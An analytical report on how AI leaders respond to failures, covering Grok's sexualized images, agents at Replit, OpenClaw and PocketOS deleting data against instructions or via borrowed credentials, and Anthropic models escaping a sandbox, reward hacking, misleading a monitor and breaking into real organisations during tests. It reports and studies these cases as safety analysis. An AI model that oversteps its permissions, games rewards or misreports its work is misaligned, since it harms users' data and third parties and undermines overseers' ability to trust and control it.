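On 3 January Musk put the blame on users, warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI first restricted the tool on 9 January, when it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers but did not apply the limit to the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Nolan's *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (2026) reports that critics called the change "insulting" and "not effective".

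Five days later the company said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had banned the chatbot by 16 January, and Britain and Canada had opened investigations. The Washington Post found that Americans could still make such images in the app. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on the platform.

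Each restriction followed more public pressure, much as with Bing and the flattering version of GPT-4o, so the restrictions do not show that seeing the images changed Musk's mind. xAI later advertised for more safety staff, but Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, left in February. *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) reports that a former employee told The Verge that Musk was "actively" trying to make Grok "more unhinged".

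The European Commission also opened an investigation, which had not finished by December 2026. European law requires X to assess the risks of its own service. Its three annual reports never mentioned Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), so anyone who relied on them would have known less about Grok than an ordinary user of X. One of the reports rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

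Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies over sexualized images in November 2026. Virginia claims that for the companies "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). SpaceXSI, the new name of Musk's AI company, replied that sexual content involving minors was "abhorrent" and that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. New Mexico's suit, filed on 1 December, also names Musk personally. It alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the defendants that Grok was prone to producing such images. The state's announcement does not date the warnings, according to *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The case could reveal documents showing what Musk heard before December 2025.

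### What counts as a failure

Virginia's phrase is a lawyer's accusation, but it describes a real difficulty. Leaders act on what they regard as failures, and two people can disagree about which of a model's answers are failures. Musk apparently counted both an opinion he disliked and a refusal to make a risqué picture as failures, though a safety tester might have seen the refusal as the guardrail working.

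Musk treated at least one harmful output, Grok's praise of Hitler, as a fault and spent hours trying to prevent it. Refusing harmless requests is also a fault in a chatbot, and a leader who never used one might underestimate it. But leaders who use a chatbot experience its refusals themselves, while the harm from a missing guardrail usually falls on somebody else, like the pedestrian whom Uber's passengers never saw.

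Musk's record therefore only partly supports the idea that seeing failures makes leaders cautious. He targeted the kinds of failure he had seen, but when those were refusals, that meant loosening Grok's restrictions.

It doesn't follow that using Grok made Musk less cautious. He had objected for years to "woke" chatbots and what he calls censorship, and might have demanded the same changes even if he had only read a monthly report. He also had commercial reasons, because Grok lagged far behind ChatGPT. Two people told The Washington Post that in meeting after meeting he championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to the chatbot. Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January, while the scandal was in the news, than in the same period in December, and Musk boasted about its position in the app stores.

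A leader's definition of failure also affects what testers and trainers look for. xAI originally told staff on several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's outputs, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. Two people said this policy had changed by the summer of 2025, and one who worked on images was told that labelling AI nudes of people was fine. After the change, reviewers had less reason to report such images as failures.

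## Executives whose own AI agents misbehaved, 2025–2026

A chatbot's worst answers usually hurt people other than the leaders of the company that made it. An agent, a model that can also act on a computer, can damage whatever its user connects it to, including an executive's own work. A software investor in July 2025 and a safety researcher at Meta in February 2026 each watched an agent delete things they had told it to leave alone. Sam Altman reported no such loss, but he gave up a precaution after two hours because his agent was so useful.

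### Replit and Jason Lemkin's database

Replit sells an agent that builds software from plain-language instructions, a practice called vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software business community SaaStr, spent more than 100 hours building an app with it. According to SaaStr's account, the agent then deleted the app's live database, which held about 1,200 records of executives and nearly as many company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which prohibits any changes, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

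The agent also told Lemkin that the data was gone for good, but he managed to restore it. Fortune (2025) quotes the agent's apology for "a catastrophic failure on my part" and reports its explanation that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. That explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can make up a plausible story about its own behaviour, just as this one did about the lost data. Lemkin's account puts more weight on Replit's use of a single database for both testing and live data, when he had assumed there were two.

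Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, learned of the deletion from Lemkin's posts on X. "We saw Jason's post," he wrote on 20 July in a message quoted by NDTV, calling the deletion "unacceptable". He said he had contacted Lemkin as soon as he saw the news on Friday morning, 18 July, and promised a refund and an investigation, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Lemkin had posted screenshots of the agent's replies, so Masad probably read some of them. But Lemkin, a customer, had chosen which replies to post, and Masad did not describe any similar failure in his own use of the agent.

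Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate test data from live data, make projects easier to restore and add a mode that let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. Replit launched separate databases as a beta for new apps on 21 July, the day after Masad's message, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), which condenses Replit's blog posts. A Replit post of 29 July presented the company's new safety features as a way to prevent a repeat of what had happened to Lemkin.

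Replit had started work on separate databases well before the deletion, although the feature looks like a chief executive's response to a vivid failure within three days. Plushcap lists a Replit post of 15 May called "Replit: The Safest Place for Vibe Coding", and its summary of what appears to be the same post mentions separate databases. In a thread on Replit's forum, *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game*, a customer worried that each update would ruin players' progress. Another user replied that a Replit employee was testing the database split, and linked to the employee's post on X. The number in that link dates the post to 2 July, sixteen days before Lemkin reported the deletion.

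Lemkin's loss therefore did not give Replit the idea. It may have hastened the launch, or only given the company a reason to publicise a launch already scheduled. The incident is more likely to have caused the planning mode, since Masad introduced it by saying that Replit had heard "the 'code freeze' pain loud and clear". The mode let users discuss plans without risking the code, but SaaStr's account says it would not truly enforce a freeze, which was what Lemkin had wanted.

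The rule about databases was still in place in 2026. According to Replit's documentation from that year, the agent can read a copy of the production database but can't change the database itself. Lemkin remained hopeful about vibe coding, and told Fortune that apps built this way would eventually be good enough for many commercial uses but weren't yet.

### Summer Yue's test inbox

Summer Yue directs research at Meta on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she connected her main email account to OpenClaw, a non-Meta agent she ran on a computer at home. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting them anyway. She could not stop it from her phone, and wrote that she "had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb". TechBriefly reports that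 the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt.

Yue had been more careful than most users. She had first tested the agent for weeks on a small, low-stakes inbox, where it worked well. She had also deleted every instruction she could find telling it to be proactive, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

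Yue thought the size of her real inbox had made the difference. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches that limit, the agent's software compresses the earlier text, a process called context compaction. Yue believed that her instruction to wait for approval was lost during compaction. Her diagnosis is provisional, because she acknowledged that she might also have missed one of the instructions to be proactive.

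If she was right, more testing of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model can hold the text of 400 emails. An agent checking a test inbox of 50 emails would never fill that space if each check started a new session, so it could tidy the inbox every day for a year without losing the instruction. An inbox with 5,000 emails could trigger the fault on the first day. A long run of successes is some evidence that a random failure is rare, but Yue's weeks of success were no evidence about this fault because the conditions that caused it never arose. One trial on a copy of her real inbox would have taught her more than another month with the small one.

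Yue's experience also shows a weakness in SaaStr's sensible advice after the Replit deletion, which was to give agents minimal permissions at first and expand them based on "demonstrated reliability". Yue did roughly that. But the method works only if the early tasks resemble the later ones in the ways that affect reliability, and she had no obvious reason to think that the number of emails would affect whether the agent followed her instructions.

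Fortune (2026) describes Yue as briefly the most talked-about person at Meta, but it is unclear whether the company changed any rule because of the incident or whether she went on to use agents differently. She was testing someone else's product on her own email, and a research director doesn't necessarily decide what Meta releases or which agents its staff may use. Her post shows that the failure embarrassed her and that she was willing to tell the public about it.

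### Two hours with Codex

When Altman installed Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, he decided never to let it control his computer without checking what it was doing. In a question-and-answer session with developers on 27 January 2026, he said he gave in after two hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule* quotes his reason: "the agent seems to really do reasonable things".

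Two uneventful hours are almost no evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. Altman seems to have understood this, but he came to trust his agent anyway. He told the same audience that failures might be catastrophic but were so infrequent that people would "slide into" trusting agents and hope for the best.

He may not have concluded that the agent was safe. At a Cisco summit a week later, he said his resolution had lapsed "because it was so useful", according to the transcript in Sozai's *Frontier Models & AI*. Checking takes a little time at every step, and the accident it might prevent rarely happens, so on an ordinary day the precaution seems pointless. People in the near-miss experiments also took more risk without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely.

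The only fault Altman described at the summit was a nuisance. When an agent read his messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, it marked them as read, which disrupted how he kept track of them. Ordinary use soon reveals a fault like that, as with the hard braking in Uber's cars, but may never reveal what the agent would do if it received a malicious email or misunderstood an order to delete something.

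Altman later restored part of the precaution. Stellar Moments' *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman* (2026), a summary of the January session, reports that he had never turned full access off. But at the Cisco summit, which PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says Full AI Companies Are Possible* dates to 3 February, he said people had persuaded him that he "really shouldn't have it running like that". He now had two laptops "until I figure out how this is all going to work". He may have changed his mind between the two events, or the January summary may be imprecise. Either way, he attributed the precaution to other people's arguments rather than to an accident. This is slight evidence that a warning can outweigh a leader's own good experience, although Altman didn't say who had persuaded him or what the agent could still reach from the second laptop.

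Meanwhile, OpenAI was making Codex available to more people. *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company released a desktop app on 2 February, as competition with Anthropic was intensifying. On 16 April an update allowed Codex to operate a user's computer, according to OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026). Both launches were consistent with Altman's remark to the Cisco audience that giving an agent full use of a computer and browser "leads to incredible stuff". But OpenAI had commercial reasons for both launches regardless of what happened on his laptop, and he did not say that his experience had influenced either one.

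Mike Krieger of Anthropic was more cautious at the same summit. According to The Jerusalem Post, he thought most people were not yet ready to give AI full autonomy over their computers. Altman partly agreed, saying that nobody had a great answer yet to the conflict between security and usefulness.

### Personal habits and company rules

The three episodes provide very different evidence about company decisions:

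| | Replit | Yue and OpenClaw | Altman and Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior trust | Lemkin assumed that test and live data were separate | Weeks of success with a small inbox | Two hours of reasonable behaviour |
| What the person saw | Lemkin saw the deletion; Masad read his posts | The agent deleting emails against instructions | A nuisance, but no reported disaster |
| Personal response | Lemkin became more sceptical of the agent's claims | Stopped the agent by hand; later habits unclear | Dropped the checks, then began using two laptops |
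| Company decision | Separate databases, easier recovery and a planning mode | Unclear | Released Codex more widely and let it operate computers |
| Evidence linking them | Replit cited the incident, but had already begun the database split | Unclear | Altman's enthusiasm and the timing only |

Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known how often AI "lies", "the same things would have happened", except that he would have challenged the agent's claim about the lost data. Challenging it could have helped him recover the database sooner, but only Replit could block the agent from deleting it.

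A choice that is reasonable for a leader personally can also be a bad basis for a company rule. Suppose that giving an AI agent full access to a computer leads to a disaster for one user in 10,000 each week. One person could expect a disaster about once every 190 years, and might sensibly accept that risk to work much faster. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that more than 3 million developers used Codex every week. If all of them gave it full access, about 300 would have a disaster each week, and Altman's use of a second laptop would not protect them.

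OpenAI could still learn something about its product from Altman's two hours. If the chief executive stops checking an agent on the first day, a safeguard that relies on users' patience probably won't last long with other people either. Altman said he expected them to behave as he had. The company could test this by counting how many users turn the checks off and how soon.

A rule also works better when it limits what an agent can do. An agent can disregard or lose instructions like Lemkin's, written in capital letters, or Yue's request to wait. Replit later removed its agent's ability to change live data. Yue could similarly have let her agent read her email but not delete it.

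Even with a separate test environment, someone has to find every route to the live data. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a coding agent called Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, in late April 2026. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026), which apparently describes the same case, reports that the deletion took nine seconds. The agent had been working in a test environment, a protection Lemkin had lacked. When its login details caused a problem, it found a key to the company's cloud storage in an unrelated file and used that instead.

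## Anthropic's withheld and delayed models, 2022–2026

Anthropic, which made Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion, has several times chosen to hold a model back or slow its training. If seeing failures makes leaders cautious, these decisions should have followed failures that Anthropic's leaders saw. One of the four decisions below followed failures, though it is unclear which leaders saw them. The other three rested mainly on predictions, in one case about a model that did not yet exist.

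### The first Claude, 2022

Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it in-house. *Core Views on AI Safety*, published the following year, explains that the company was wary of demonstrating frontier capabilities and preferred to use the model for safety research. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The company wrote that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed by then.

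The statement attributes the decision to "we" and doesn't mention any failure. Anthropic's researchers had seen failures, because in August 2022 they published nearly 39,000 attempts by crowdworkers to make the company's language models do harm. But the stated worry was about speeding up the whole field, which would have applied equally to a perfectly behaved Claude.

Anthropic's leaders held Claude back while no rival had a comparable product and released it once one did, which is what we would expect if competition matters more than experience. But the company's stated reason, that it feared starting a race, would also explain this timing, since there is less to fear once somebody else has started one. A young company with no consumer product might also have waited for ordinary business reasons. Anthropic published its explanation in the month it launched Claude, when a reputation for restraint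 was useful.

### Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, mostly ones that maintain or defend important software. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and the company wanted defenders to have a head start. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer presumably made this choice. According to the model's system card, the company's scaling policy did not require the restriction.

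This was a finding about capability. A model that finds a flaw when a tester asks it to is working as intended, and the danger is that someone who wants to exploit the flaw might ask too.

Staff had also seen Mythos Preview misbehave. In one test described in the system card, a researcher asked an early version to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and to send a message if it succeeded. It escaped, and the researcher received its email while eating a sandwich in a park. Without being asked, the model had also posted details of its method on some obscure public websites. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes another case, in which the model used low-level access to a computer to search for users' login details.

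There is no sign that the unexpected email from the escaped model decided the terms of release, vivid as that experience was. By the summer Anthropic was selling another model, Claude Fable 5, to the general public with classifiers, separate programs that block prohibited hacking. Selected partners were using Claude Mythos 5 without them. That arrangement makes sense if the company's main fear was misuse by customers. Anthropic may also have benefited from the publicity and from reserving an impressive model for large organisations.

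Misbehaviour led to a less public decision. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff noticed during training in February that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to its answers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Both were signs of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the exercises that had taught the model these habits and resumed from an earlier version.

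The rollback is the clearest case at Anthropic of people seeing a failure and acting on it. They acted quickly and targeted exactly the failure they had seen. The rollback also set work back by only three days, and the company doesn't say whether anyone senior had to approve it.

Familiarity with such faults did not always make staff more careful. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged training exercises that might be flawed, and staff reviewed each flag. The company later found that some reviewers had dismissed real problems as false alarms, which left flawed exercises in use for longer. By April, faults were appearing faster than staff could handle them, so Anthropic froze all changes to the exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the exercises for repair.

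### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

In seven test runs during 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems because a misconfiguration had given them internet access. Their instructions had described a simulation without internet access.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that nobody at the company noticed the incidents at the time, and that staff went looking only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. They began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day, as soon as they found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day they had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July they told the two affected organisations they could reach, neither of which had detected anything. Anthropic published its account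 three days later.

The review covered 141,006 runs, six of which involved break-ins, or about one in 23,500. An executive who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing a break-in. Each of the six runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so reading even one would have taken a while. Anthropic used AI agents to search the runs.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found a set that the agents had missed in the first search. It contained a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unread for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

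How much a reader learns from test transcripts depends heavily on which ones they get. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests on Mythos 5, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. A reader given ten of the 43 transcripts at random would have had a 93% chance of seeing at least one of these nine runs.

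It is unclear how the findings reached Anthropic's leaders. The company's posts use "we" throughout and don't mention whether Dario Amodei, the chief executive, read any of the transcripts. Someone with authority must have heard quickly, because the tests stopped within a day, but that person may have acted on nothing more than a one-line message that Claude had reached the internet.

### Reading the same transcripts twice

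Even people who read the transcripts initially misdiagnosed the incidents. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the company took this as what Claude believed. Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis in September, after finding that the models had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

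The diagnosis changed after researchers restarted the models from points partway through the original runs, sometimes with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that it was on the real internet made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise that they came from a real system.

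One of the other models, an unreleased one for internal research, had stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. In July, Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for "cautious optimism". But when researchers reran the model from the same stage, it usually continued the attack, so the first result may have been luck. This is another case of the near-miss problem, because Anthropic treated a narrow escape as a sign that newer models were safer, although it did warn in the July report that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

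So an executive who had read every page of these transcripts in July would probably have reached the wrong explanation. The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which read it for signs of reckless behaviour. When researchers tested the monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, it concluded that nothing real was at stake. Probing the models helped, but specialists needed weeks to do it properly.

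### What changed after the incidents

Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks, and some were still suspended at the end of August. When the tests resumed, a new classifier monitored the models for attempts to probe or leave the sandbox and could block the action, end the run and alert a person. Outside testers had to check that each environment was sealed and each task solvable. They also had to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions that might be false.

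These measures fit the failures closely, as one would expect from people who had just examined them. Some were broader, because a faulty training exercise could produce many kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It added tests modelled on the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

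Anthropic did not withdraw Mythos 5. On 31 August partners still had access to it without the hacking safeguards, and the company was drafting rules for how they should use it. Anthropic argued that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That may be right, but these partners have the model for cybersecurity work, so ordinary use is a strange standard to apply.

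### METR reads the risk report

Anthropic's leaders could also draw on the company's 186-page August 2026 Risk Report. In it, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). According to the same post, Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one set of classifiers.

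*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

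METR's review was light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. METR says Anthropic redacted nothing and that METR's conclusions did not change. Still, much like a board member, METR was judging the models from a document the company had written.

The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows why METR might have wanted more. One supporting claim there is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe, unknown misalignment unlikely in the current ones. The report also offers other arguments, and lists as a limitation that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale. But the claim about experience has the same weakness as Summer Yue's weeks of success with a small inbox. It also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure, yet nobody had noticed the January break-in,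 which was already in Anthropic's files on the date the report covers.

METR found a similar pattern in the report's section on the risks of AI automating research and development, where it had far more access, including to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR had also reviewed the equivalent section of the previous report, from February, and concluded that Anthropic's case did not adequately support its conclusion.

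If the risk is low mainly because the models aren't capable enough to do much damage, that protection disappears as they improve. A company that accepted METR's reasoning would want better security and alignment in place before training the next model, even if nothing had gone wrong.

### Six weeks before the next model

On 30 November Amodei announced such a delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", and in particular better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Amodei wrote that the decision was not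 prompted by any safety or security incident, or by any credible concern about one.

No leader could have seen this model fail, because it did not exist yet. Anthropic had to rely on a forecast of the model's capabilities, and any direct experience had to come from earlier models.

The break-ins probably did contribute. In September Anthropic wrote that they had "changed our view of how severe the consequences" of known kinds of misalignment could be. Amodei's statement is compatible with this if he meant that nothing new had happened in the autumn. People who have recently learned that their own models broke into other people's computers will forecast the next model's behaviour differently, even if they don't cite a particular incident as a reason.

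What Anthropic learned about its AI's capabilities may also have contributed to the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions rumours that weekend that the company's AI had found ways to defeat encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A model that can find such weaknesses is a valuable target for theft, but it isn't known whether Anthropic had found them before it decided on the delay.

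Amodei also described two decisions separate from the training delay. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also limited one model's internal use while it strengthened monitoring. The pause in releases was a response to a shortcoming Anthropic had found in its safeguards rather than in a model's behaviour.

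### Two or three days

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effect of the training delay using a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works. The estimate is that six weeks without pretraining, while other research continues, will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the nominal delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

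Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, to keep AI from improving its successors too quickly. Lifland's group predicts that if the company continued this throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

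All of these figures come from a model of events that have never happened, and the group describes the uncertainty as high. They also estimate how much the delay slows progress, which wasn't its main purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it slows progress by only a few hours.

The 14-day wait could also give staff time with a new model before they rely on it to build the next one. Two weeks is long enough for them to notice something like the notes to "the reviewer". The break-ins were in the records for months, and staff would not have caught them during the wait unless somebody had been reading those records.

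### Restraint as a business strategy

Anthropic's shares had begun trading that month, and they rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. That makes it hard to call the delay a sacrifice for shareholders, though Amodei could not have counted on the rise, and investors may have been reacting to something else.

Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its market debut, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The July disclosure had also met with suspicion. In *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, an analyst at Constellation Research jokingly summarised its message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3."

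Amodei openly treats reputation as part of the plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, so that those companies will copy it. On this theory, a safety measure does the most good when it also wins Anthropic staff, customers or praise. That makes it nearly impossible for outsiders, and perhaps for Amodei himself, to tell whether Anthropic adopted a measure for safety or for profit.

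What Anthropic gives up would be a better guide, but outsiders can't easily check it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would use the computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on such a public deception. Staff transfers are harder to fake. Amodei says Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it has to give something up and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

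Some of the people closest to the unreleased models think their leaders are not worried enough. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This would fit the idea that contact with a failing model makes people cautious. But worried employees are the most likely to talk to a reporter, and Mills doesn't report how much the executives had used the same models.

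An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company's record supports this, since all of the break-ins by its models happened during testing, and one of the models responsible was a research model it had never released.
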